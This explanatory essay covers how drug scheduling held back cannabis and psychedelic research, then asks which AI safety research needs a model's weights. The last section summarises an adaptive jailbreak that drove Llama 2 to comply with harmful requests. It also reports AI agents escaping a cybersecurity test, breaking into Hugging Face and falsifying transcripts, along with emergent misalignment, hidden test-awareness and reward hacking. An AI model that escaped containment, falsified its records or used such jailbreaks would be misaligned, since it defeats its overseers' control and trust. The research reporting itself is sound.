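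There is no clear sign that research grew either. In GAO's figures, active registrations for Schedule I drugs other than psilocybin fell between 2021 and 2023. Those totals combine cannabis with many other drugs, so cannabis registrations could still have risen. Two years is also a short time for a new grower to harvest a crop and find customers. But if the monopoly had been the main obstacle to cannabis research, ending it would probably have produced a more visible increase.

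### The circularity complaint

Scientists object more broadly that Schedule I makes it hard to collect the evidence needed to move a drug out of it. For many years the DEA would recognise an accepted medical use only if controlled clinical trials supported it. If researchers can't get both a registration and a lawful supply, they can't run those trials, and the drug stays in Schedule I.

Robert Mikos, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, calls this the "Tyranny of Science". Vanderbilt Law's *While Marijuana Will Soon be Rescheduled, the Federal Government's Drug Scheduling System* summarises his argument. He notes that the DEA wanted multiple controlled trials showing that a drug works, the same standard the FDA applies to new medicines. By his count, only one Schedule I drug, the CBD epilepsy medicine Epidiolex, met that test in 50 years.

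So a drug can get out of Schedule I, but Epidiolex had unusual advantages. Its developer, the British company GW Pharmaceuticals, grew its own cannabis in Britain and had the money for large trials. A university researcher who depended on NIDA had neither an independent supply nor that much funding.

In 2023 the health department used a different test for cannabis, based largely on whether doctors already had experience with it, which doesn't require completed traditional trials. More than 30,000 practitioners had authority to recommend cannabis to over six million registered patients, and the FDA found credible scientific support for some uses, including pain. Mikos thinks the test merely replaces one barrier with another, the "Tyranny of the Majority", because doctors can gain that much experience only after many states have legalised medical use. He writes that about 90% of Americans support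 legal medical cannabis, but less than a quarter support legalising psychedelics such as psilocybin. He expects psilocybin, MDMA and LSD to stay in Schedule I for the foreseeable future.

Mikos was writing about a 2024 proposal to reschedule all cannabis. The government's narrower April 2026 order is even less of a precedent for other drugs, because it relies on a treaty, the Single Convention. The Controlled Substances Act lets the Attorney General put a drug in whichever schedule he thinks best carries out a treaty, without making the usual findings about abuse and medical use. But this power applies only to treaties in effect on October 27, 1970, and the treaty that covers psilocybin, LSD and MDMA dates from 1971.

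Mikos would have the DEA weigh a drug's potential for abuse, its tendency to cause dependence and its medical use together. A relatively safe drug could then leave Schedule I before anyone had proved that it worked. Read literally, though, the statute has no schedule for a drug with a low potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, because Schedule I requires a high potential for abuse and Schedules II to V require an accepted medical use. The DEA has filled this gap by treating medical use as decisive. Mikos's approach would allow more research, but a court would have to accept the findings listed for each schedule as a guide rather than as strict conditions.

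### What moved to Schedule III

The White House has since accepted much of the scientists' complaint. On December 18, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14370, *Increasing Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research* (2025). In it, he said that cannabis's Schedule I status "has impeded research" and linked the shortage of research to the lack of FDA-approved products. He told the Attorney General to finish moving cannabis to Schedule III as quickly as the law allowed, but the order didn't itself reschedule it.

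Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, signed Order 6754-2026 on April 22, 2026. It took effect six days later and moved only some cannabis.

| Material | Status under the April 2026 order |
|---|---|
| FDA-approved drugs containing cannabis or THC from the plant | Schedule III |
| Cannabis, extracts and plant-derived THC covered by a state medical licence | Schedule III |
| Recreational cannabis, even where a state allows it | Schedule I |
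| Bulk cannabis without a state medical licence, including the crops of federal research growers | Schedule I |
| Extracts and THC not yet in an approved drug or covered by a state medical licence | Schedule I |
| Synthetic THC | Schedule I, except for products such as Marinol that had already moved |
| Hemp | Outside the schedules, though a narrower legal definition took effect in November 2026 |

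The first category seems to have been almost empty. In 2024, the neuroscientist Joerg Leheste noted in Scientific American's *Marijuana's New Legal Status Must Spark More Research* that the only psychoactive cannabis-type drugs with FDA approval were synthetic. The order therefore mostly affected state medical programmes at first.

Because of the treaty, Blanche kept bulk cannabis in Schedule I, where production quotas and DEA crop purchases already apply. For state-licensed growers who register with the DEA, the agency will meet the treaty's purchase requirement by buying each crop at a nominal price and selling it back to the grower for that price plus a fee. The DEA once thought the treaty allowed only one grower, but this procedure could accommodate the medical growers of forty states.

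### What changed for a researcher

Suppose a pharmacologist wants to study how cannabis from her local dispensary affects driving. Before the order, federal law didn't allow her to buy it and give it to volunteers. Under the order, she can obtain it without liability if she holds a DEA registration for cannabis research and the seller has a valid federal registration when it hands over the product. The DEA also promised not to count such a purchase against her registration. This directly addresses the problem that Vergara and colleagues identified.

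However, the new regulations don't clearly allow the dispensary to sell to her. Growers may transfer cannabis to distributors and other growers, distributors may transfer it to dispensers and other distributors, and dispensers may supply people whom state law allows to have it for medical purposes. The regulations don't list researchers among the permitted recipients. The promise to researchers is in the explanation that precedes the regulations, and it covers only the researcher's liability, so a cautious dispensary might refuse to sell to her.

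She would also need to find a federally registered seller. Trela explains in *The Realities of Rescheduling Medical Cannabis* that the Justice Department opened its registration portal to medical dispensaries first, with growers, distributors and testing businesses to follow. The pharmacologist still can't use recreational products unless she can get them through the old Schedule I channels. Trela also notes that enrolment in medical programmes has been falling in states that allow recreational sales, so medical products may not represent what most people there use.

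Reason's *Medical marijuana rescheduling is legally puzzling but a 'huge win' for patients* (2026) counted scientists among the winners. Hogan Lovells was less positive, noting that studies of bulk cannabis, extracts or THC still face the Schedule I review, security rules and quotas. The firm also doubted that the state-licensed route would be much use for large trials. It saw a clearer benefit for drug companies, which can now expect an approved cannabis medicine to go into Schedule III rather than the stricter Schedule II.

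That seems to be the better reading for anyone developing a medicine. The pharmacologist with the driving study could gain more, but only if a registered dispensary will sell to her.

### The rest of the plant

In a separate proceeding, the government is considering whether to move all other cannabis to Schedule III. The Justice Department first proposed this in May 2024 and received nearly 43,000 comments, but the hearing planned for January 2025 never took place. A new hearing began in the summer of 2026, and the DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026) provides transcripts for eleven days of it. The DEA admitted only opponents of rescheduling as outside participants.

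On September 29 the judge, Derek Julius, paused the case to consider a new GAO report on how the government schedules drugs. Hasse's *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (2026) explains that the report made no finding about cannabis. GAO found that the DEA had agreed with the health department in all 84 cases that reached a final decision, but that the agencies' written policies had gaps. Julius accepted the report as evidence in October and refused to hear more testimony, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) by NORML, which campaigns for legalisation.

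Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that the parties had filed their final briefs by November 6. In early December, Julius still hadn't announced a recommendation. The DEA will make the final decision and can reject his recommendation, as it rejected Bittner's in the Craker case.

Leheste expects that moving all cannabis to Schedule III would simplify licensing, lighten security requirements and reduce paperwork for researchers. But he also blames high costs, a shortage of funding and stigma for the lack of large clinical studies, and rescheduling would affect these problems only indirectly.

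Opponents are trying to overturn the April order. Smart Approaches to Marijuana, which campaigns against legalisation, and a drug-testing trade association have sued, and Nebraska, Indiana and Louisiana followed in May with a *Petition for Review* (2026). In September, a federal appeals court refused to block the order while litigation continues (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). The House Appropriations Committee has approved a spending bill that would stop the Justice Department from using its funds to reschedule cannabis, though Congress dropped similar language the year before. If the challengers win in court, state-licensed medical cannabis could return to Schedule I, and a laboratory using it in a long study could lose its supply partway through.

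## Why psychedelic research collapsed, and how far scheduling was to blame

Schedule I made cannabis research awkward but never stopped it, whereas research on LSD as a treatment stopped altogether. American psychiatrists began working with LSD soon after it reached the country in 1949, and their last study ended in 1976. Many scientists blame Schedule I, which Congress created in 1970, but the steepest fall in LSD research came in 1966.

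### The rise and fall in numbers

Sandoz, the Swiss company that discovered LSD, supplied it, and later psilocybin, to psychiatrists who wanted to study the drugs. They used LSD in two main ways. In psycholytic therapy, patients took repeated low or medium doses to help them recover memories and lower their defences during psychoanalysis. In psychedelic therapy, which Canadian psychiatrists developed to treat alcoholism, patients took one high dose after a course of psychotherapy, in the hope that a mystical experience would change how they saw their lives. Canadian researchers reported in the 1950s that half of their chronic alcoholics improved after other treatments had failed.

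There seems to be no consistent yearly count of American psychedelic studies, only partial ones. *Prohibited or regulated?*, by the historian Matthew Oram (2016), gives figures for the 1960s from FDA files and congressional hearings. *Psychedelic therapy without durable effects* (Passie and van Elk, 2026) reviews the controlled trials that followed. *Funding Success of United States Federal Grant Applications Proposing to Study Therapeutic* (Barnett, 2025) covers recent funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

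| Period | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | LSD investigators sponsored by Sandoz | 17 |
| Early 1966 | LSD investigators sponsored by Sandoz | About 70 |
| May 1966 | Approved LSD research programmes | 9 |
| 1965–1977 | Controlled trials of psychedelic therapy published in the United States and Canada | At least 11 |
| 2006–2020 | Trials of psychedelic-assisted therapy with direct NIH grants | 0 |

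The 17 investigators were those left after Sandoz had just cut off researchers in private practice and others without government backing. The size of that cut is unknown, so the first two rows are weak evidence of rapid growth. Oram dates the start of the decline to that year.

### The case against Schedule I

The best-known argument that drug laws were to blame came in 2013 from psychopharmacologist David Nutt, forensic scientist Leslie King and pharmacologist David Nichols. Writing in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, they cited a count of more than 1,000 clinical papers on LSD, covering 40,000 patients, between the 1950s and the mid-1960s. They argued that the law had imposed a de facto ban since then. Two British professional associations endorsed their call for reform, according to Imperial College London, where Nutt worked. In *Illegal Drugs Laws* (2015), Nutt blamed the United Nations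 drug treaties for perhaps the greatest restrictions on medical and life sciences research.

Much of their 2013 evidence came from Britain, which has its own Schedule 1 for drugs with no recognised medical use, including LSD, psilocybin and MDMA. Heroin is in Schedule 2 because British doctors can prescribe it. Any British hospital could therefore hold heroin, but it needed a special licence to hold psilocybin, and only three of several thousand hospitals had one. A licence took about a year to get and cost thousands of pounds, and the police made regular checks afterwards.

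Licensed researchers still had to obtain the drugs. Nutt received a quote of at least £100,000 for 100 doses of psilocybin for a trial in people with depression. Britain's Medical Research Council had agreed to fund the trial, but the trial couldn't start because the team had found no supplier that met the manufacturing standard for medicines. In the United States, one company charged about $12,000 for a gram of psilocybin, and the drug's cost ruled out a larger follow-up to a nine-person study of obsessive-compulsive disorder. A Canadian team spent more than four years getting permission to import MDMA from Switzerland after the health regulator and an ethics board had approved its study.

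These cases show that the law could make supply expensive as well as slow. Few companies wanted to make a drug that required its own manufacturing licence, secure storage and extensive paperwork. Nutt, King and Nichols knew of no significant diversion of research drugs into recreational use, though they had no figures to support this.

Their evidence explains the original collapse less convincingly. They quote Senator Robert Kennedy asking why LSD projects that had been worthwhile six months earlier no longer were, and say he was questioning the DEA. He was actually questioning the head of the FDA in May 1966, four years before Schedule I was created and before the DEA existed.

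They also compare the drugs with heroin, which they say American scientists hardly study because it is in Schedule I, but later in the same article they say that laboratories do a lot of research on it, mainly in animals, to understand addiction. Barnett notes that federally funded psychedelic research after the 1970s mostly studied the drugs as substances of misuse. Schedule I allowed research on harms to continue where a funder wanted it, so a lack of interest in the drugs' benefits must explain part of the gap in research.

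### The 1962 law and the only supplier

The answer to Kennedy's question begins with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required a company to prove with "adequate and well-controlled" trials that a drug worked before selling it. The amendments also gave the FDA control over research on unapproved drugs. From 1963, anyone who wanted to test one in people had to file an investigational new drug application (IND), with data on the drug's chemistry, manufacture and effects in animals.

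Sandoz filed investigational new drug applications for LSD and psilocybin, but limited them to hospital research under the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), a state agency or the Veterans Administration, which the new law didn't require. The FDA's pharmacologists thought the safety data were too thin and recommended considering whether to end the studies. The agency's medical staff let them continue because Sandoz could point to more than 1,000 papers that recorded no deaths or serious side effects.

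The government left the decision about who could study LSD largely to Sandoz, the company that made it. Harold Abramson, a New York psychiatrist who had worked with LSD since 1951, was among those who lost Sandoz's support. He still had some of the drug, and FDA officials told him he could file his own IND, but he needed data that in practice only Sandoz could provide. The company refused to share it, and the FDA wouldn't consult its own copy without Sandoz's written consent. In 1965 the FDA rejected his application for lack of evidence that the drug was safe enough to test, while Sandoz's investigators went on giving the same drug to patients. Abramson never resumed his clinical research.

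The FDA had other reasons to turn down the International Foundation for Advanced Study, a California group that had given psychedelics to about 350 people. It too lacked Sandoz's data, and in addition three of its proposed investigators had no medical or psychological training and its new medical director lived in New Jersey. Before 1963, Sandoz could have decided for itself whether to supply such a group. Under the new rules, the group would have struggled to get permission to test any drug.

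Sandoz, whose patent had expired, then stopped sponsoring LSD research in April 1966, citing publicity about misuse and a growing black market. Officials had known by late 1965 that it planned to do so. Because Sandoz had insisted on being the only sponsor, about 70 investigators lost their legal basis for using the drug. The FDA, NIMH and the Veterans Administration persuaded Sandoz to let 12 of them continue while they filed their own INDs, and NIMH took over the remaining stock. By Kennedy's hearing in May 1966, nine programmes were left, though some of those that ended had been about to finish anyway.

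Public alarm helped drive away Sandoz, the only supplier. Harvard had dismissed the psychologists Timothy Leary and Richard Alpert in 1963 over their research with psychedelics, which had turned into heavy informal use among colleagues and students. Congress banned the unauthorised manufacture and sale of LSD in 1965 and its possession in 1968, but neither law stopped researchers who had an IND.

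But alarm alone doesn't end a drug's medical use. Amphetamine provoked a similar outcry in the 1960s, and the 1965 law covered it too, yet doctors kept prescribing it. Amphetamine already had an accepted medical use, which LSD never acquired.

### Trials that disappointed

The 1962 law also changed what counted as good evidence. In the preferred kind of trial, neither patients nor staff know who received the drug. But patients can usually tell whether they have taken LSD, and the psychiatrists who used it believed it worked only as part of psychotherapy, which is hard to standardise.

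Oram (2012), in *Efficacy and Enlightenment*, examined four trials of LSD for alcoholism that NIMH funded between 1963 and 1968.

| Lead researcher | What the trial compared | Preparation and therapy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Hollister, California (72 patients) | LSD with a stimulant | A discussion of the patient's drinking, but no psychotherapy | No advantage for LSD |
| Keith Ditman, California | LSD with a stimulant or a tranquilliser | A setting designed for LSD, but no psychotherapy | LSD sessions were no more therapeutic; the trial didn't measure later drinking |
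| Arnold Ludwig, Wisconsin (176 patients) | LSD with psychotherapy and hypnosis, LSD with psychotherapy, LSD alone, or no drug | A two-hour interview beforehand | All four groups improved over a year, with no significant difference |
| Albert Kurland, Maryland (117 patients) | A high dose of LSD with a low dose | About 20 hours of psychotherapy beforehand | More high-dose patients had largely recovered at six months, but the advantage faded |

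In Kurland's trial, 53% of the high-dose patients had largely overcome their drinking problem after six months, compared with 33% of the low-dose patients. At 18 months the figures were 54% and 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The high-dose group also started with more married patients and more high-school graduates, which may have improved its results.

Oram argues that the first three teams designed their trials so strictly that they no longer tested psychedelic therapy. Hollister's patients didn't know the name of the drug they might receive. Ludwig's team called a short session of ordinary psychotherapy under LSD "psychedelic therapy", and only 8.4% of its patients had a mystical experience. Charles Savage, who worked with Kurland, complained that Ludwig's team had made no effort to test the treatment it was criticising. Ludwig, whose study won an award from the American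 Psychiatric Association, replied that his patients who had mystical experiences did no better than the rest.

Others are less inclined to blame trial design. In *Regulation of human research with LSD in the United States (1949-1987)*, Katherine Bonson (2017) finds that Kurland largely met the new requirements but other investigators often fell short. She treats the 1960s studies as pilot work. Passie and van Elk think the early controlled trials were good for their time. Most of the 11 they reviewed found no improvement that lasted beyond a few weeks.

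Krebs and Johansen pooled six of the alcoholism trials in 2012 and reached a more favourable estimate. Nutt, King and Nichols cite it as showing that LSD worked at least as well as any other available treatment. Both conclusions could be true, since LSD's benefit could have been short-lived and still matched that of the other treatments, which were poor. But in 1974 NIMH reported that LSD had no therapeutic applications, and it stopped funding the research.

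### What the timing can show

Schedule I was created in 1970, so it can't have caused the collapse of 1966 or the negative results that came before it. At least six of the 11 trials in Passie and van Elk's review appeared before 1970. The collapse may even have contributed to LSD's placement there. As Oram explains, officials treated FDA approval as the test of medical use, so any drug with a potential for abuse but no approval would end up in Schedule I. If a company had won approval for LSD in the 1960s, it would probably have gone into a lower schedule, as amphetamine did.

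The new law could still have hastened the end of the research between 1970 and 1976, when researchers needed a registration as well as an IND. In a 1972 survey of readers of the magazine *Behavior Today* who were interested in psychedelics, 81% called government red tape a large obstacle. FDA officials replied that they received few applications, which they attributed to disillusionment with the drugs. They added that scientists were managing to study marijuana under the same rules. But applications would also be scarce if the rules were deterring researchers, so the shortage doesn't favour the officials' explanation over the researchers'.

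Oram thinks disappointing results explain the decline of the 1970s better than regulation does. His account is strongest for the 1960s, where he can follow individual applications through the FDA's files. He shows that officials tried to keep LSD research going and that the surviving studies were larger and better designed. He has less direct evidence of why researchers gave up after 1970.

The dates are even less useful for explaining the long gap after 1976. By then the drugs were in Schedule I, NIMH had given up on LSD, no company was sponsoring it, and approval required difficult trials. *Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?*, a review of the historical scholarship, concludes that the causes "acted in concert". Public alarm may have led to both scheduling and the loss of funders, in which case the two would coincide even if neither caused the other. Schedule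 I probably prolonged the gap, but we have no good way to say by how many years.

### Looking for studies that nobody proposed

Brian Barnett, a psychiatrist at the Cleveland Clinic, tried to find out whether psychedelic researchers had trouble winning federal grants. In 2023 he emailed a survey to the researchers behind 50 highly cited psychedelic papers, posted it on Twitter and encouraged recipients to pass it on. Ten researchers answered. Since the early 1990s they had sent NIH 24 applications to study psychedelics as treatments, mostly in cells or animals. NIH funded four (16.7%), compared with an average of 23.4% for its standard research grants from 1998 to 2023.

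That difference amounts to less than two grants, because 24 applications would have produced between five and six at the average rate, and these produced four. With a sample this small, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 5% to 37%, which easily includes the NIH average. This range is too narrow, because it treats the applications as independent, although the four grants went to only two people.

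Barnett also found that none of the three to six applications made before 2006 succeeded. For later ones, he estimates a success rate of 19% to 22%, close to the NIH average of 20.6% for those years. So the survey shows little sign of recent discrimination, but it includes too few early applications to tell whether there was any before 2006.

The sample was also self-selected. NIH doesn't release rejected applications, so nobody outside the agency knows what share of them Barnett found. Researchers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and so may those who had done well. The survey also couldn't measure the chilling effect directly, because it asked about applications people had made. One respondent came close to describing it, recalling that NIH staff had discouraged further proposals before any review, but the obstacle in that case was the funder rather than a DEA licence.

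The Transmitter's *What Trump’s psychedelics executive order means for basic neuroscience* contains more direct testimony about licensing. Alex Kwan, who studies psilocybin at Cornell University, says approval to work with a Schedule I drug can take up to a year. He and Shawn Lockery, a neuroscientist at the University of Oregon, often hear from colleagues who want to study psychedelics but find the licensing process intimidating.

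Some scientists avoid needing a licence by working with DOI and DOC, two psychedelics that activate serotonin receptors as LSD and psilocybin do but weren't in Schedule I. Kwan calls them "a bit of a loophole". This behaviour is better evidence of licensing's effects than scientists' opinions of it. The two drugs' popularity suggests that licensing changes which drugs people study, though it doesn't show how many people gave up on psychedelics entirely. In June 2025 a DEA judge supported placing both compounds in Schedule I, while acknowledging that this would harm research, but the DEA had not done so by April 2026.

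### A revival inside Schedule I

Research on people resumed in the early 1990s, when NIDA paid for a study of DMT, another psychedelic. NIDA also funded animal research on ibogaine as a treatment for addiction. The results were favourable, but NIDA refused to pay for the human trials that researchers proposed next.

Private donors took over much of the role that Sandoz and NIMH had played. In the late 1990s researchers began meeting informally to plan new studies, and a psilocybin programme started at Johns Hopkins University in 2004. Charities gave small grants, among them the Heffter Research Institute, the Beckley Foundation and MAPS, which also sponsored the cannabis trial in veterans. Later studies reported that psilocybin relieved distress in people with terminal cancer and, at least for a while, depression. Companies then began to invest. NIH did not fund its first modern trial of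 psychedelic-assisted therapy until October 2021, when it supported a test of psilocybin in people trying to stop smoking.

All of this happened while the drugs were in Schedule I. People with money, a supportive institution and a lot of patience could work within the rules, as the growth in psilocybin registrations also suggests. MAPS needed all three for MDMA. The drug's supporters kept up interest after the DEA scheduled it in the 1980s, but the first controlled trial in patients wasn't published until 2010. In that trial, about 80% of those who took MDMA for PTSD improved, compared with about 20% of those on placebo.

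The successes don't show how many researchers lacked such support. Of the nine people in Barnett's survey who had failed to get an NIH grant for at least one project, three never found other funding. The others turned mainly to their own institutions or to psychedelic charities. Barnett adds that donations have become harder to get because potential donors increasingly prefer to invest in psychedelic companies.

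Passie and van Elk suggest that scarce money also favoured treatments built around one or two high doses, which are cheaper to test than long courses of therapy. Much the same approach had failed to produce lasting benefits in the 1960s and 1970s, and they describe the modern evidence on depression as mixed, especially on how long any improvement lasts. *History, Hype, and Responsible Psychedelic Medicine*, a study of psychedelic researchers, warns that the revival carries some of the risks that helped end the first wave, including research abuses and results that others couldn't reproduce.

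### The 2026 executive order

On April 18, 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14401 to speed up research on psychedelics for mental illness and widen access to them. He told the FDA to review these drugs faster and set aside at least $50 million from the health department for state-run research programmes. He also asked the Attorney General to review any product containing a Schedule I drug, and consider moving the product to Schedule III, once it has successfully completed Phase 3 trials for a serious mental disorder. Phase 3 trials are the large trials that normally precede approval.

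Clinical researchers have the most to gain. The company Compass Pathways and the nonprofit Usona Institute are running Phase 3 trials of psilocybin for depression. MDMA's position is less clear, because the FDA rejected it for PTSD after Lykos Therapeutics completed a Phase 3 trial, and the company planned another. Ginger Nicol, a psychiatrist at Washington University in St. Louis, told The Transmitter that even if trials were judged successful, it was unclear how the government would decide on rescheduling.

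Basic neuroscientists, who study how the drugs act on the brain, have to wait for someone else's trial to succeed. Lockery said the order might not be "the breakthrough the basic research community has been looking for", but he thinks moving psychedelics to Schedule III would have a dramatic effect. The imbalance in licences has changed little since 2019. In March 2026, about 900 researchers were licensed to study Schedule I drugs and nearly 8,700 to study drugs in the other schedules.

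The order's reference to products also matters. That month's cannabis order treated approved medicines more leniently than bulk material, and Britain had earlier done much the same with Sativex, a cannabis medicine for multiple sclerosis. If psilocybin follows that pattern, a doctor could prescribe an approved capsule under the lighter rules, while a laboratory that wanted the pure compound for mouse experiments would still need a Schedule I registration.

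The order also does little to fund such experiments. Scott Thompson, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Colorado, welcomed the government's support but was disappointed that it didn't come more directly from NIH. He said NIH had underfunded psychedelic research and blamed this for some of the field's current problems.

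## Which AI safety research needs the weights

Some neuroscientists avoid the licensing rules for psilocybin by working with DOI, a similar drug that wasn't in Schedule I. AI safety researchers do something comparable when they study an open-weight model because they can't get a closed model's weights. How much a restriction on weights hinders their work depends on which experiments need weights and how well an open-weight model can substitute for a closed one.

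The best-known early case for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. It argued that auditors who could only query a model would miss faults that others could find by examining its internal activity, fine-tuning it or using its weights to design stronger attacks. Researchers have since done much of this on more capable models, so there is now better evidence of what each kind of access adds.

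### Research sorted by the access it needs

Tests of what a model can do usually need only its outputs. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open-weight and closed models at hacking. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. They also attacked simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps to take over and would keep a human expert busy for about 20 hours. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, and about as well on the networks as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put it four to seven months behind the frontier.

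Outputs can also include the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which developers monitor for signs of trouble, but this record can mislead. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The outside groups METR and Redwood Research investigated, mostly by reading about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's report or in OpenAI's.

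**Output probabilities.** The next-word probabilities that some services return can reveal changes in a model's behavior that are too small to alter its text. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used them to test safeguards. They added a string of text to a harmful request, altered the string a little at a time, and kept the changes that made the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure". Combined with a carefully written prompt, this got three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model to comply with all 50 test requests. Without the probabilities, they would have seen one refusal after another and couldn't have told which changes brought the model closer to complying. Anthropic's service didn't show probabilities, so they used other methods to defeat Claude's safeguards.

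**Fine-tuning through a service.** In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The team could discover this without the weights, but it couldn't look inside GPT-4o to see what the training had changed.

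**Reading internal activity.** *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English. The tool consists of two retrained copies of the model. One writes a description of the activity, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

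Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Someone reading only the transcripts would have missed these cases. The training doesn't guarantee that the tool's descriptions are true, so the team checked the findings with other methods. An auditor could use the finished tool with access only to the model's internal activity, but building it requires the weights because both halves of the tool start as copies of the model.

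Probes are simpler and don't have that requirement. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in a model's recorded activity. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports probes that detect when a model is cheating to get a better score. Goodfire says they are efficient enough to work in real time.

**Full possession of the weights.** Fine-tuning can give a model behaviour that its outputs rarely reveal. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked for such behaviour by comparing fine-tuned open-weight models with the originals, neuron by neuron (a neuron is a small unit of arithmetic inside the model). The fine-tuned models had deliberately implanted flaws, including the kind that Betley's team had discovered. The comparison identified neurons behind the implanted behaviour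 and helped an auditor find that behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This is probably the clearest case for access to weights, because a regulator who only asked the models questions would see lower scores on hazardous topics and could easily conclude that the unlearning had worked.

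Possession also helps with research that needs only outputs, because the developer can't alter or withdraw a copy that a laboratory already holds.

### One interpretability study, step by step

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He adds that the exact figure depends on what counts as a single job. Cammarata disputes the view, held by many researchers for years, that individual neurons are too muddled to study. In one famous example of a muddled neuron, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

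The technical details are in a companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studies a related open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. At each layer, the model represents the current word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, *x*. A neuron combines *x* with two lists of its own weights, *g* and *u*, to get a single number called its activation:

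*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

Here SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero. The neuron then multiplies *a* by a third list of weights, *w*, and adds the result to the model's running calculation. The activation changes with every word, while *g*, *u* and *w* are fixed parts of the model's weights.

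The team first runs the model on ordinary text and records the activations. A researcher with black-box access can't complete this step, because the service returns only words and perhaps their probabilities. The researcher can't work out the activations from the words either, because many different patterns of activation could produce the same words.

Next, the team switched neurons off to find out which activations matter. For each word, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only some of the groups of neurons in a layer. The team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that most weak activations contribute little. A researcher who could read the internal activity but not change it couldn't run this experiment, since a recording can't show what would have happened with the neurons off.

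To learn what a neuron does, the team then traces which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They sort these connections into groups, one for each role. Most neurons had only one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron related to Colorado had a rare second role involving tornadoes.

The weights themselves are hard to replace here because the direct connection between two neurons depends on the *w* of the earlier one and the *g* and *u* of the later one. Without those numbers, a researcher would have to infer connections by switching neurons off one at a time and watching for effects.

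*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of what researchers can learn from *w*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the model more likely to write "John", whether the text is about the biblical evangelist or about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An automated description based on the texts that activated the neuron didn't mention "John".

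Finally, Goodfire's team has AI agents write a short description of each neuron, then tests the description. Another model, given only the description, distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired. The agents also wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion words and word pieces. Writing those passages requires only reading the activations, but the substitution test again requires changing the model while it runs.

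A developer could support most of this study through a remote service that let outsiders read and overwrite the model's internal activity. But the service would have to offer every operation the researchers needed, including ones they hadn't thought of when the study began. Cammarata also followed how neurons developed during training, which even the finished weights don't allow. That requires saved copies from earlier stages or the means to train the model again.

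The open weights also let other people check the result. Eighteen days after the companion paper appeared, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputed part of it after tests on 23 open models. It pointed out that Goodfire had excluded one permanently active set of neurons from its cuts. If those neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. The group behind the post is pseudonymous and new, and had attracted no comments when it posted, so its figures deserve some caution. But anyone with the hardware can rerun the tests, which they couldn't do with a closed model like Claude.

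### How much research uses open weights

No one seems to have counted how many papers use open-weight models across all safety or interpretability research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the nearest figure, but it covers science generally. Among papers that used only one family of language models, the share using open-weight ones rose steadily to 44.0% in 2026. Most of these papers apply a model to some other problem, for which a closed model is often enough. The share in interpretability is almost certainly higher, because outsiders can read the internal activity of few other models.

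Two narrower counts support that guess. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most used in research on large general-purpose models. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed interpretability research on how language models handle grammar. BERT, an open model Google published in 2018, and its variants accounted for 58% of the results. GPT-2, from 2019, brings the total for the four most studied models to 62%.

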